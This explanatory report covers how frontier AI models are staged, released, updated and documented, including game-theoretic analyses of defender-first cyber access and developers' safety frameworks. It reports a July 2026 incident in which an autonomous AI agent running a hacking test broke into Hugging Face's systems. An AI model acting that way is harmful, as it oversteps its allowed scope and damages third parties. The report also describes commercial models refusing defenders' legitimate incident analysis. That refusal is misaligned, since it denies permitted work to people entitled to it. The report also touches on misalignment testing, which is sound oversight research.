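# How frontier AI models are released and updated, and what staged access, version names and change logs reveal

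## Background: the stages of a release and the parts of a system that can change

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. A few companies build such models, including OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini). Developers decide who may use a new model, when, and with which safeguards, and what to publish about it. Developers keep making these decisions after launch because they continue to change the model and the software around it for as long as the service runs.

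Most people outside the company cannot inspect any of this directly. They see a name in a menu, the model's answers, and whatever documents the developer chooses or is required to publish. How much they can work out from these depends on how the developer stages the release and which parts of the service it can change without changing the name.

### From training to retirement

An imaginary model called Larch 2 starts with a training run, in which computers adjust billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, until the model predicts text well. Further training teaches it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Staff on the project can see test scores and half-trained versions, but outsiders may not know that Larch 2 exists.

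The company then starts using the model internally. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it. This stage differs from development because the system is already doing useful work. The internal version can differ considerably from the one that customers later get. Employees often use a "helpful-only" version, built to comply with any request, and they may give it powers that no customer gets, such as write access to experimental code or the ability to start new training runs.

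*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on how companies govern their internal use of AI, predicts that the most advanced future systems will first be used inside the companies that develop them. Outsiders see very little of this use. A public release produces user reports, press coverage and researchers' analyses whether or not the developer cooperates, as Kwon and Casper point out, but internal use produces none of these. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) likewise found that far less is known about how companies decide on internal use than about how they decide on external releases. A model may therefore have been doing consequential work well before its public launch date.

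Before launch, the company may let a few outside specialists test Larch 2, usually under confidentiality terms. They see more than customers will but less than employees do, and the public learns what they found only if someone publishes it. The results inform the deployment decision, which is whether, how and on what conditions to release the model. Ziosi and colleagues explain that risk-management standards treat this as a loop in which the developer assesses the risk, adds safeguards and assesses again. If the risk is still too high, the developer adds more safeguards, holds the model back, or recalls it if it is already out.

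A limited preview often comes next, open to people on a waiting list or to organisations that the company has vetted. A standing arrangement for vetted users is called a trusted access programme. OpenAI's *Changelog* for its developer platform includes an example from August 2026 called Daybreak, for people who defend computer systems. Approved defenders in its "Blue" tier use general-purpose models to find and fix security flaws. The "Red" tier requires separate approval and gives access to models trained for this work, such as GPT-5.6 Cyber, which users may use against systems they have permission to attack. Members of such a programme can observe model abilities that the public cannot.

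General availability is the stage at which any eligible customer can use the model. Those customers can now measure Larch 2's performance, try to break it or report problems with it. Eligibility rules can still exclude many people. According to its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI brought its flagship GPT-5.6 Sol to ChatGPT in July 2026 for paying subscribers but not for free users.

After release, a model is updated and eventually retired, though not necessarily everywhere at once. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, but changed nothing for software developers at that time. It notifies developers before shutting down a model so that they can test a replacement, and warns that preview models can be shut down with less notice. Some customers can arrange dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown date. Once a closed model is retired, though, most outsiders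 can no longer rerun old tests to check earlier claims about it.

### From closed to open release

Larch 2 never left its developer's computers, but other models have. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) arranges the release options on a six-level scale.

| Level | What outsiders can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, and they may not know the system exists | DeepMind's Gopher |
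| Gradual or staged | More at each step, while the developer studies the risks in between | OpenAI's GPT-2 |
| Hosted | Type requests into a site or app that the developer runs | Midjourney |
| Cloud or API | Send requests from their own software, and sometimes train the model further | OpenAI's GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | Run, study and alter the weights on their own machines | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | All of that, with the training data and code as well | BLOOM |

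Moving down the table makes outside audits and research easier but misuse harder to control. Staged release fits the scale a little awkwardly because it describes how access changes over time, while the other levels describe access at a single point. For example, OpenAI released GPT-2 in steps in 2019, and the model ended up downloadable. Solaiman also treats gating, or choosing who gets access, as a separate decision that a developer can combine with hosting, an API or downloads.

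A model's place on the scale does not determine who can use it in practice. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) calculated in *Beyond Release* that running Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights anyone can download, takes at least eight Nvidia H100 processors even in a compressed form. The processors cost about $25,000 each, or about $200,000 in total, not including servers. A closed model with a free chatbot reaches many more people, including people with bad intentions and few technical skills.

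The hosted and API levels are the usual places for what Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, named structured access: letting people use a model through a service the developer controls, without giving them its weights. Shevlane starts from the idea that a model is both information and a tool. The weights are a file that people can copy and inspect, and with the right computer they can also run it to produce essays or computer code. A developer can let people use the tool while keeping the file private.

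Structured access needs two kinds of control. Use controls govern who may use the system and for what. The developer can build them into the model, for instance by training it to refuse some requests, or into the surrounding procedures, by vetting customers and closing the accounts of those who break the rules. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from removing the use controls or building a copy without them. Shevlane argues that withholding selected pieces of information is a poor substitute, because people either know too little to use the technology at all or enough to use it for anything. For example, Microsoft researchers worried about offensive output published their chatbot DialoGPT without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users then either got no text or found substitute code online and had a complete, working chatbot.

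A developer that hosts its model can revoke access because every request passes through its computers. It can't revoke access to downloaded weights, which run on someone else's machine with no further contact. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, list what a host can do after release: monitor use, limit its rate, detect odd activity, cut off a user, update safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model. The developer can do none of this for a copy that has left its servers, and the new holder can train the safeguards away. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B with under $200 of computing, and conclude that a safety test of the original reveals little about its derivatives. Weights can also become public before the developer intends. Stability AI planned to offer its image generator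 Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before releasing the weights, but Solaiman recounts that they leaked after 12 days.

Shevlane concedes that structured access concentrates power in the developer. He responds that governments or independent bodies could set the rules of access, and that open release gives each user freedom but no say over how others use the technology. This addresses the complaint about who decides, but does less for outsiders who want to know what is running. Someone who keeps a downloaded model can go on using the same version, which Solaiman and colleagues count as an advantage of local hosting. Customers of a hosted service have no such copy, and the developer can change the product overnight through the same control that lets it withdraw a dangerous ability.

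### The three layers of a deployed service

Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, sort the possible alterations into three layers.

The model layer consists of the weights. A developer can change them by training the model further, by distillation (training a smaller model to imitate a larger one), or by compression. The most common compression method, quantization, stores each weight with less numerical precision. The model then needs less memory and costs less to run, but sometimes loses some quality.

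The system layer is everything the developer adds around the model's weights. It includes the system prompt, which gives the model standing instructions before the user's first message, and safety classifiers, which are separate AI systems that detect risky requests or answers and block or redirect them. It also includes the routing software that chooses which model handles a request, tools such as web search, and the amount of computing the developer allows for each answer.

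The surface is how users reach the service, either through a chatbot or through an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send requests. The same model can behave differently on each. On its *System prompts* page, for example, Anthropic notes that updates to the prompts for its web and mobile apps do not apply to its API.

Suppose that on Monday someone asks the Larch 2 chatbot how much ibuprofen an adult can take. It gives a dose, a warning about kidney disease and advice to check with a pharmacist. On Tuesday the company adds a line to the system prompt telling the model to keep answers short, and the warning disappears. On Wednesday it installs a stricter safety classifier, which wrongly flags the question as being about self-harm and blocks it. On Thursday it loosens the classifier and starts routing short questions to a cheaper model, which gets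 the dose wrong. The menu has shown "Larch 2" all week, and the company has not changed Larch 2's weights. A safety test run on Monday would no longer describe the service on Thursday, although its results would still hold for those weights.

Real cases are usually milder. Some models spend time reasoning before they answer, and ChatGPT users can choose how much. On January 10, 2026, OpenAI reduced the two shorter settings for GPT-5.2 Thinking because it had seen that users preferred faster replies. It also reduced the "Extended" setting by mistake and didn't restore it until February 4, so for 25 days users who chose "Extended" got less reasoning under the same name. OpenAI has also described using a router to move sensitive parts of a conversation, such as those showing signs of acute distress, from one model to another.

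System prompts change more often than model names do. Anthropic released Claude Haiku 4.5 with a prompt dated October 15, 2025, revised it on January 18, 2026, and published another version on November 9, 2026, according to Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 system prompts* and Willison (2026), *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*. Willison, a programmer who tracks these texts, also found that a newer model, Claude Fable 5.1, produced detailed rules missing from its published prompt when asked about a tool for ending abusive conversations. A model's output about its own instructions is weak evidence, but Anthropic confirms that the published prompts are incomplete. For current models, it publishes only one version of the core prompt, which is used in some chats with web search turned off.

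### Snapshots, aliases, system cards and change logs

A snapshot is a fixed version of a model, and its identifier should always refer to that version. An alias is a name that the provider can point to a newer snapshot. In Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* guide, `claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929` is a snapshot, and `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias that points to the most recent dated snapshot of that version. Some identifiers without dates, such as `claude-sonnet-4-6`, are also snapshots, because Anthropic dropped dates from its identifiers starting with that generation.

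Other aliases are redirected to new models often. OpenAI points `chat-latest` to the latest model used in ChatGPT, and redirected it in May, June and August 2026. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, kept the identifier `deepseek-chat` while the model behind it went through ten documented releases in nineteen months, by Abraham and Bucknall's count. Software that calls an alias automatically gets each new model's improvements and any new faults.

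Parts of a system can change even when the model snapshot stays the same. Anthropic promises not to change the weights or configuration behind a model identifier, but says that its request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic (the procedure that picks each next word) can change and occasionally cause minor differences in behaviour. OpenAI gave a narrower assurance in February 2026, when it made GPT-5.2 about 40% faster for API customers and said that the model and its weights were unchanged. The announcement gave customers no way to check this.

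A system card, which some developers call a model card, is the document a developer publishes with a model to report its capabilities, safety tests and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 includes tests of whether the model could help with chemical and biological weapons, could automate AI research, or was seriously misaligned, meaning that it pursued goals its makers did not intend. Anthropic ran these tests under its safety framework, the policy a developer publishes on which capabilities call for which precautions. The results predate deployment, so the card does not cover changes the company makes to the service afterwards.

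Later changes go into a change log, a dated public record for a model, a service or a document. Readers can easily confuse these three kinds of log.

A model log records changes in how a model behaves. In March 2026, for instance, OpenAI noted that it had updated GPT-5.3 Instant to use fewer teasing phrases at the end of its replies. A product log covers the service that customers buy, so it may list a new model alongside a price cut and a redesigned menu. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* cover its API and developer tools, but the company keeps separate logs for its apps and for Claude Code, its programming assistant, so anyone tracing one change may have to read several logs.

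The third kind lists corrections to a document about a model, rather than changes to the model itself. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 opens with a page headed "Changelog", where one entry corrects a test score from 70.7% to 70.6%. Some corrections can matter more, such as one that narrows the description of an earlier commitment from "all future models" above a certain capability to "all future frontier models", to match Anthropic's original wording. Anthropic also lowered a web-research test score in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 74.72% to 74.01%, after better cheating detection flagged nine more answers.

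An outsider who follows a release through its stages and records might hope to learn about the model's abilities from test results and from using it. The terms of access might also show how risky the developer thinks the model is. A company that withholds a finished model from paying customers gives up revenue, so the delay suggests concern about risk, though a shortage of computing capacity or a wish for publicity could also explain it. Whether the system in use is the one the developer tested is the hardest thing to establish. Outsiders would need a chain of custody, which is a link they can check between the system in the safety evaluation and the system answering their requests. A silent update, which is a material change that the developer does not disclose, breaks that link.

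## Theory: when giving defenders a model first should reduce harm

The case for giving some people a powerful model early comes from software security. Someone who finds a flaw in a program usually tells only the people who maintain it and gives them a fixed period, often 90 days, to release a patch before publishing the details. Publishing at once would let attackers use the flaw against every machine that runs the program, while waiting indefinitely would give the maintainers little reason to hurry. Arora, Telang and Xu analyzed this trade-off in 2008 and found that the best deadline lies between the two extremes.

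Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, name three conditions that make the waiting period work. Attackers must not already know about the flaw. The maintainers must be able to patch it before someone else finds it. Users must then have time to install the patch before attackers compare the old and new versions of the program and build an attack from the differences.

These conditions held fairly well while finding flaws took scarce human skill. *SoK*, a survey of AI's effects on vulnerability research (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), cites an estimate that outsiders rediscover about 5.7% of privately held flaws each year. At a steady rate, that is about 1.4% in 90 days, so a maintainer who needed all 90 days to fix a flaw ran little risk of an outsider finding it first.

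AI that finds flaws cheaply raises the risk, because many people can run the same model on the same code and get the same results. In October 2026, three parties reported the same flaw in the programming language PHP within six weeks, and attackers tried to exploit it before the waiting period ended. Linux maintainers now ask people to treat any bug found with a language model as public. AI can also shorten the time between a patch and an attack. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, used public patches to write working attacks on browser engines within hours.

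So far, the median times to fix flaws and to list attacks on them have barely changed. In a sample of 1,417 published advisories, Lbath and colleagues found that the median time from report to fix was between 96 and 119 days every year from 2016 to 2026. Among flaws that attackers used soon after publication, the median delay before the US government listed an attack has been two to five days since 2022. The records do not show whether defenders have kept up with a growing number of flaws or attackers do not yet use these tools at scale.

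### The release game

Landolt and colleagues consider giving defenders a head start with the model rather than with knowledge of a flaw. Even if attackers will find the flaws anyway, a lab can give defenders a better tool for a while. The paper models this as a game between a lab, a defender and an attacker. The lab commits to a policy and the other two respond, which economists call a Stackelberg game.

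The lab's policy is a window, W, which is the number of weeks for which the defender has the new model and the attacker does not. The game lasts 48 weeks, and the lab can choose between:

- **Public release (W = 0).** Both sides get the new model immediately.
- **Pre-release (W of 1 or more).** The defender gets it immediately and the attacker gets it when the window ends.
- **Embargo.** Neither side gets it, and both keep using the previous model throughout.

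The defender and the attacker then race over one flaw, each taking one action a week. The defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it. The attacker has to find the flaw and write an exploit (working code that uses the flaw), and can then attack every week. Each action's chance of success depends on which model that side has, except that shipping a tested patch always works. A side that fails can try again the next week. Once the patch is out, the attacker can also try to reconstruct the flaw from it.

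In the game, users take about nine weeks to install a patch after it ships, which matches an industry average of 63 days for fixing known flaws. A week of attacks does the defender 1 unit of damage when no machines are patched, and proportionally less as users install the patch.

The lab's payoff is:

payoff = defender's welfare − c × (weeks withheld from the attacker)

The defender's welfare is the negative of the damage it suffers, minus a small penalty for each action. The delay cost c is 0.05 units a week and represents what the lab loses by holding the model back. The total delay cost is therefore 0.05 × W for a pre-release and 2.4 units for an embargo, which lasts the full 48 weeks. For each policy, Landolt and colleagues work backwards from the last week, calculating each side's best move given what would follow. They then pick the policy with the highest payoff.

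### A worked example with Mythos Preview

Suppose the new model is Mythos Preview and the previous one is Claude Opus 4.6. Landolt and colleagues put the weekly chance of finding a flaw at 0.31 with Mythos and 0.22 with Opus 4.6. The chances are 0.26 and 0.14 for writing an exploit, 0.31 and 0.24 for writing a patch, and 0.37 and 0.29 for testing the patch. If a step succeeds with probability *p* each week, it takes 1/*p* weeks on average.

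With a public release, the attacker is ready after about 7.1 weeks (1/0.31 + 1/0.26). The defender ships after about 10.2 weeks (1/0.31 + 1/0.31 + 1/0.37 + 1), three weeks too late. If the attacker has only Opus 4.6, the attack takes about 11.7 weeks to prepare (1/0.22 + 1/0.14), and the defender ships first.

Treating these averages as fixed dates gives a rough figure for the harm from one flaw. After a public release, the attacker has 3.1 weeks in which nobody has the patch. It then has nine more weeks in which the unpatched share falls steadily to zero, which do as much damage as 4.5 weeks of full exposure. The total is 7.6 units. The same arithmetic for the other policies, leaving out the small charge for the defender's actions, gives:

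| Policy | Attacker ready (week) | Defender ships (week) | Damage | Delay cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public release | 7.1 | 10.2 | 7.6 | 0 | 7.6 |
| Pre-release of 12 weeks | 11.7 | 10.2 | 3.1 | 0.6 | 3.7 |
| Embargo | 11.7 | 13.2 | 6.0 | 2.4 | 8.4 |

An embargo does less damage than a public release here because the attacker's lead is half as long, and it ranks last only because of the penalty for delay. The pre-release ranks first by a wide margin, and 12 weeks is just long enough to keep the attacker on the older model until the attacker's average finishing date.

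The full game, which allows for luck and for attacks built from patches, supports the same conclusion. When both sides move from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, attack frequency rises from 0.27 to 0.34, while the defender's welfare hardly changes (from −13.8 to −13.2). The waiting times help explain why. With GPT-4o, the defender would ship a patch after about 35 weeks and the attacker would be ready after about 39. Better models speed up both sides, but the attacker has fewer steps and gains more from them, so the attacker now finishes first. Users still take nine weeks to install the patch, whichever model is used.

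A pre-release restores some of the defenders' lead. For Mythos Preview, the best window is 12 weeks if there is one flaw to fix and 24 weeks if there are two. The 24-week window lowers attack frequency from 0.34 to 0.27 and improves the defender's welfare by about 3.5 units compared with a public release.

Landolt and colleagues also tested how much this depends on their estimates of the models' abilities. For each of four successive upgrades, from GPT-4o through to Mythos Preview, they solved the one-flaw game 150 times with randomly varied success rates. Pre-release was the best policy in 80% to 95% of the runs. It did worst for the small step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 and best for the step to Mythos Preview, where the chance of writing an exploit nearly doubled. The defender's results depended most on how quickly it could write and test patches.

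### How the assumptions affect the result

Nobody has measured the delay cost. Landolt and colleagues tried a range of values and chose one for which the best window is neither zero nor the maximum. The 80% to 95% figure therefore covers uncertainty about the models' abilities but not about the delay cost. In this game, a longer window can't hurt the defender, because it only keeps the attacker on a weaker model for longer. The delay cost is therefore the only reason to end the window and release the model publicly, and a high enough delay cost makes public release the best policy.

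The success rates are also uncertain. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 simulated a panel of five experts, including a malware analyst and a compliance officer, to estimate each model's weekly chance of success at each step from benchmark results. Because the five personas ran on one model, they are likely to share its mistakes, so the differences between their estimates probably understate the true uncertainty. A window is less useful than it appears in the game if the panel overstated how much better Mythos is at writing exploits, and defenders need a longer one if the panel overstated how fast they can test patches.

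*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) studied the firms that got Mythos Preview early through Anthropic's Project Glasswing. Relative to Chinese technology firms without access, these firms more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed. They fixed reported flaws as quickly as before, and the number of flaws that attackers exploited did not change. The game with one flaw predicts 23% fewer attacks, but Mosk's counts are too small to confirm or rule out a change of that size.

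In the game, the best window doubles when a second flaw is added, but the game allows at most three flaws and real defenders face thousands. Lengthening the head start to match a long backlog would help little if the people who fix the flaws are already overloaded. In *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026) divide the work of dealing with a flaw into finding a candidate, confirming it, showing that it matters, preparing a fix, and getting the maintainers to review and ship it. They expect AI to make candidates much easier to find, leaving review and release as the bottleneck. The fix rates that Lbath and colleagues collected are consistent with this. Outside maintainers had fixed only 5% to 26% of the reports that various programmes sent them in bulk, compared with 58% to 94% of carefully selected ones, although the programmes differ in other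 ways too.

The defender in the game can see how far the attacker has got with each flaw, so it always knows which one to patch first. Real defenders don't know this, so they would do worse under every policy. Landolt and colleagues argue that pre-release would still be best, because the protection comes from the difference between the two models. That seems right as a reason to have a pre-release window, but how long it should be is less certain, since a defender who patches flaws in the wrong order needs more time.

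Leaks and rival releases both favour a shorter window, because they end the defenders' advantage while the drawbacks of delay continue. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers, so a thief could obtain a model that the lab has withheld. A rival caught up with Mythos Preview four months after Anthropic's partners got access to it, when the Chinese developer Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3. In a test by Anthropic that Lbath and colleagues cite, GLM-5.3 produced complete exploits in 12% of 410 attempts, against 14% for Mythos. A 12-week window would have ended before that release, but a 24-week window would have continued for about seven weeks after it, leaving defenders little advantage over any attacker able to run GLM-5.3.

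Finally, the game has a single defender, who always gets the new model. In practice a lab picks some defenders and leaves out others. Those left out face the situation in the embargo row of the table above, where both sides have an old model. They suffer less damage than after a public release (6.0 units instead of 7.6), but gain much less than the chosen partners. If attackers then get an equivalent of Mythos from elsewhere, these defenders ship about six weeks after the attacker is ready and suffer about 10.6 units of damage, more than under any policy in the table.

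The weakest defenders are the least likely to benefit from early access. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a policy proposal for giving cyber defenders early access to AI, expects market incentives to persuade leading organisations to take part but is less optimistic about critical organisations with immature security. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) predicts that attackers will benefit first, because poorly resourced defenders lack the money and expertise to use frontier AI well and even well-resourced ones need time. It suggests priority access as one remedy, but this helps only defenders who are able to act on it.

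### Why the argument does not carry over to biology

Defenders benefit in the game because every flaw has a patch that permanently protects any machine that has it. If a model helps someone make a dangerous pathogen, nobody can patch the weakness in human bodies. Vaccines and treatments are the nearest equivalent, but developing, testing and manufacturing them for a particular disease usually takes far longer than 12 or 24 weeks.

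In the game, the protected share of the population would grow so slowly that the window would delay the damage attackers do but barely reduce it. A delay could still allow time for measures the game doesn't include, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA to keep materials away from attackers.

For biology, then, the theory gives little support to a short head start followed by release to everyone. The remaining options are to accept the risk or to limit access for as long as the risk lasts. Toh and Jain propose lasting limits, with regulators sorting systems into tiers of access. They would put a system specialised for biological design in a higher tier than an equally capable general-purpose system.

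### The case for releasing at once

Withholding a model does no good if it mainly delays defenders. A state agency or a rich criminal group can steal the weights, train a copy on the model's answers, buy access through an intermediary or use a foreign equivalent, but a small hospital or a volunteer who maintains free software usually can't. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) argues that restriction can therefore delay defenders for longer than the sophisticated attackers it targets.

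Commey assumes that each group finds a substitute for the withheld model at a random time, at an average rate of λ per year. The chance that a group still has no substitute after *t* years is e^(−λt), which is also the share of the model's abilities that a release at that point would add, on average. In Commey's illustrative baseline, sophisticated attackers take 1.05 years on average to find a substitute, and defenders take 1.43 years. After one year, about 39% of these attackers and 50% of the defenders would still have none, so releasing the model then would help the defenders more.

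A release can also help attackers more than defenders. If attackers need five years on average to find a substitute and defenders only eight months, then after one year the release adds 3.7 times as much to attackers' abilities as to defenders'. The argument for openness therefore depends on who finds substitutes faster, and Commey notes that nobody has measured this.

A similar formula shows when a defender-first window works. Commey counts it as a success if the defenders have working protection in place before the attackers find a substitute and before the public release. The chance of this is:

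μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Here μ is the rate at which defenders turn access into protection, λ is the rate at which attackers find substitutes, and τ is the length of the window in years. If defenders take two years on average and attackers three months, a one-year window succeeds only 11% of the time, and no window, however long, would succeed more than 1 time in 9. At the baseline rates, where defenders take about five months, a one-year window succeeds about 70% of the time. If attackers instead find a substitute after four months on average, which is about how long GLM-5.3 took to appear, the 24-week window from the release game succeeds about 42% of the time.

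Landolt and colleagues fix in advance when the attacker gets the new model, so these failures cannot happen in their game. Commey's formula suggests that a lab should judge an early-access window by how fast its partners deploy protection, since even a long window can pass without protecting anybody.

Self-hosting adds to the case for openness because it makes defenders less dependent on a few closed providers, as *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out. Commey gives an example from July 2026, when an autonomous AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Its staff first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, which refused because the evidence contained real attack commands. They completed the analysis with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model running on their own computers. One incident can't show how often refusals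 hinder defenders, but it does show that defenders who have an account with a provider may still be unable to use its model in an emergency.

The main objection is that attackers with few skills and little money have no good way to find a substitute, so a public release gives them almost the full benefit of the model. Developers also can't recall weights that people have downloaded. Commey accounts for both problems and compares four policies: permanent controlled access, a defender-first window followed by open weights, immediate open weights with safeguards, and immediate open weights with minimal restrictions. Determined users can remove the safeguards, which may still deter casual users.

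With the baseline inputs, a defender-first window does best, narrowly ahead of immediate open weights with safeguards. Commey also tried 2,048 combinations of inputs. Open weights with safeguards came first in 44% of them, the defender-first window in 31%, controlled access in 18% and minimally restricted weights in 7%. These shares depend heavily on the input ranges Commey chose, so they are not probabilities. With the widest ranges, controlled access comes first almost as often as open weights with safeguards. It also does much better when casual misuse is common, coming first in 38% of cases in the highest quarter of misuse and under 3% in the lowest.

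*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) goes further and argues that policies focused only on restricting open weights may reduce visibility without a proportionate reduction in risk. The claim about risk is plausible where attackers have good substitutes, but the one about visibility is weaker because only a model's host can monitor its use.

Commey uses "release" to mean publishing the weights, so those results also do not count against every kind of early public access. In the game of Landolt and colleagues, "release" means only that the attacker gets the new model. A lab could end a defender-first window by opening a hosted service to everyone. This would give many of the excluded defenders access without the lab permanently losing control of the model, though it would not help someone in Hugging Face's position.

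### Why a window's length says little about risk

The lab in the release game cares about defenders as much as they care about themselves, and loses money by waiting. Real companies may differ on both counts. Landolt and colleagues worry that a lab will choose too short a window, because it bears the cost of the delay while most of the benefit goes to others. Commey points out that restricting access can also be profitable, because it protects subscription revenue and keeps customers dependent on the provider, whether or not it improves security. *Open Sourcing GPTs* (2025), an economic analysis of when companies publish their models, likewise finds that a bigger lead over open rivals makes staying closed more attractive. A developer whose model is far ahead of its competitors therefore has both commercial and safety reasons to hold it back.

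An outsider who knows only that a lab restricted a model for six months can't tell which reason mattered more. Commey recommends tying early access to verifiable milestones, such as tested patches, the number of protected systems, coverage of widely used open-source components, and support for organisations that could not otherwise ship fixes. Without such records, outsiders can't tell whether early access gave defenders a real head start or was a privilege that protected no one.

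## Developers' own documents: how release decisions are made and recorded

Developers publish two kinds of document that might explain why they released a model or held it back. A safety framework, written in advance, sets out rules for release, and a system card reports how the company applied that framework to one model. Reading the two together shows how much of a release decision followed from the rules and how much the company decided on other grounds.

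### What the safety frameworks require

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on July 8 and has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons, and the higher one if it could substitute for the rare specialists needed to develop new ones. The third covers AI systems that have wide access to sensitive assets and could plausibly carry out sabotage. The fourth covers automated research, and a model would cross it by replacing all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost or by helping to double the pace of AI progress.

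For each threshold, Anthropic separates what it will do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. On known weapons, for example, it promises to keep its existing protections, including safety classifiers, exemptions for trusted users, and security for the weights. It also recommends that every frontier developer make a strong argument that its models will not make catastrophic harm significantly more likely, but it does not promise to meet that standard unconditionally. Before February 2026, Anthropic had committed to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its rivals did. It dropped this commitment because it believed that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, concludes that admitting such constraints is better than keeping commitments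 the company would not follow. It also warns that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision. They approve a risk report every three to six months and then share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the directors. The board and the trust have to approve a report only when Anthropic's case for going ahead depends largely on the risks that other companies' models already pose.

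OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. Each area has a High and a Critical threshold. A model at High must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before OpenAI releases it, and a model at Critical must also have them during development. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, reviews the test results and makes a recommendation, which OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject. A board committee oversees the decision. OpenAI uses the Preparedness Framework for its own approach to the most serious risks and a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for legal compliance.

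Google DeepMind sets "critical capability levels" in its *Frontier Safety Framework*, whose third version dates from September 2025. Its staff run early-warning tests designed to raise an alert before a model reaches one. If a model does reach one, the company must write a safety case, which is a structured argument that it has reduced the risk to a manageable level. An internal governance body must accept the safety case before the model's general release.

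| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main areas covered | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI, automated research | Biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | Weapons of mass destruction, cybersecurity, harmful manipulation, AI research, misalignment |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | Internal governance bodies |
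| After a model crosses a threshold | Keep or add the planned protections and explain the remaining risk | Safeguards before release at High, and during development at Critical | An accepted safety case before general release |

These rules only loosely determine how a model is released. OpenAI can argue that malicious users won't cause severe harm because the model resists them, because monitoring will catch them in time, or because only trustworthy people have access. A fully public launch and a preview for vetted users could therefore both meet the same threshold. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic commits to a length for early access or to rules for choosing who gets it.

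OpenAI's rules also allow it to lower its safeguards if a rival releases a model at High or Critical without comparable ones. OpenAI must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and remain more protective than the rival.

### How OpenAI applied its highest threshold

In April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had no safeguards standard for models that reached its Critical level. Under the framework, OpenAI had to halt further development of any such model until it had specified a standard, and it expected to update the framework before a model reached that level. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique written that month, pointed to the missing standard and judged that the framework wasn't much of a commitment.

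The gap became a practical problem in August 2026. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in a coming model called Astra. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet new security controls and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. On August 18, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the framework and that the new monitoring added about 20% to computing costs.

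In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI concluded on September 1 that Astra had crossed the threshold and that its safeguards were sufficient for release, and it launched the model two days later. OpenAI had delayed parts of Astra's development and release, and at first it let only a small group of testers use the model for advanced security work. Some of this caution was a response to the July break-in at Hugging Face, which agents running one of OpenAI's hacking tests had carried out. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI paused some of the company's training for two weeks afterwards.

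So the threshold did affect OpenAI's actions, but the company was still working out what a Critical model required when it already had one and wanted to release it. An outsider can't easily tell whether OpenAI chose safeguards to meet the standard or fitted the standard to the safeguards available. Who does this work at OpenAI is also disputed. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the *Financial Times* reported that the company had disbanded its preparedness team in July, while OpenAI maintains that the team still exists.

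### The decision to withhold Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic published the system card for Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026. This was the first time it had published a system card without making the model generally available. The card is unusually informative about how Anthropic reached that decision.

Early in training, Anthropic saw signs that the model would be very capable. It was worried enough to withhold the model from its own staff, also for the first time, during a 24-hour alignment review meant to give some assurance that the model would not damage the company's internal systems. An early version passed, and Anthropic opened it to internal use on February 24, the same day the rewritten scaling policy took effect. Anthropic published its test results in the card six weeks later.

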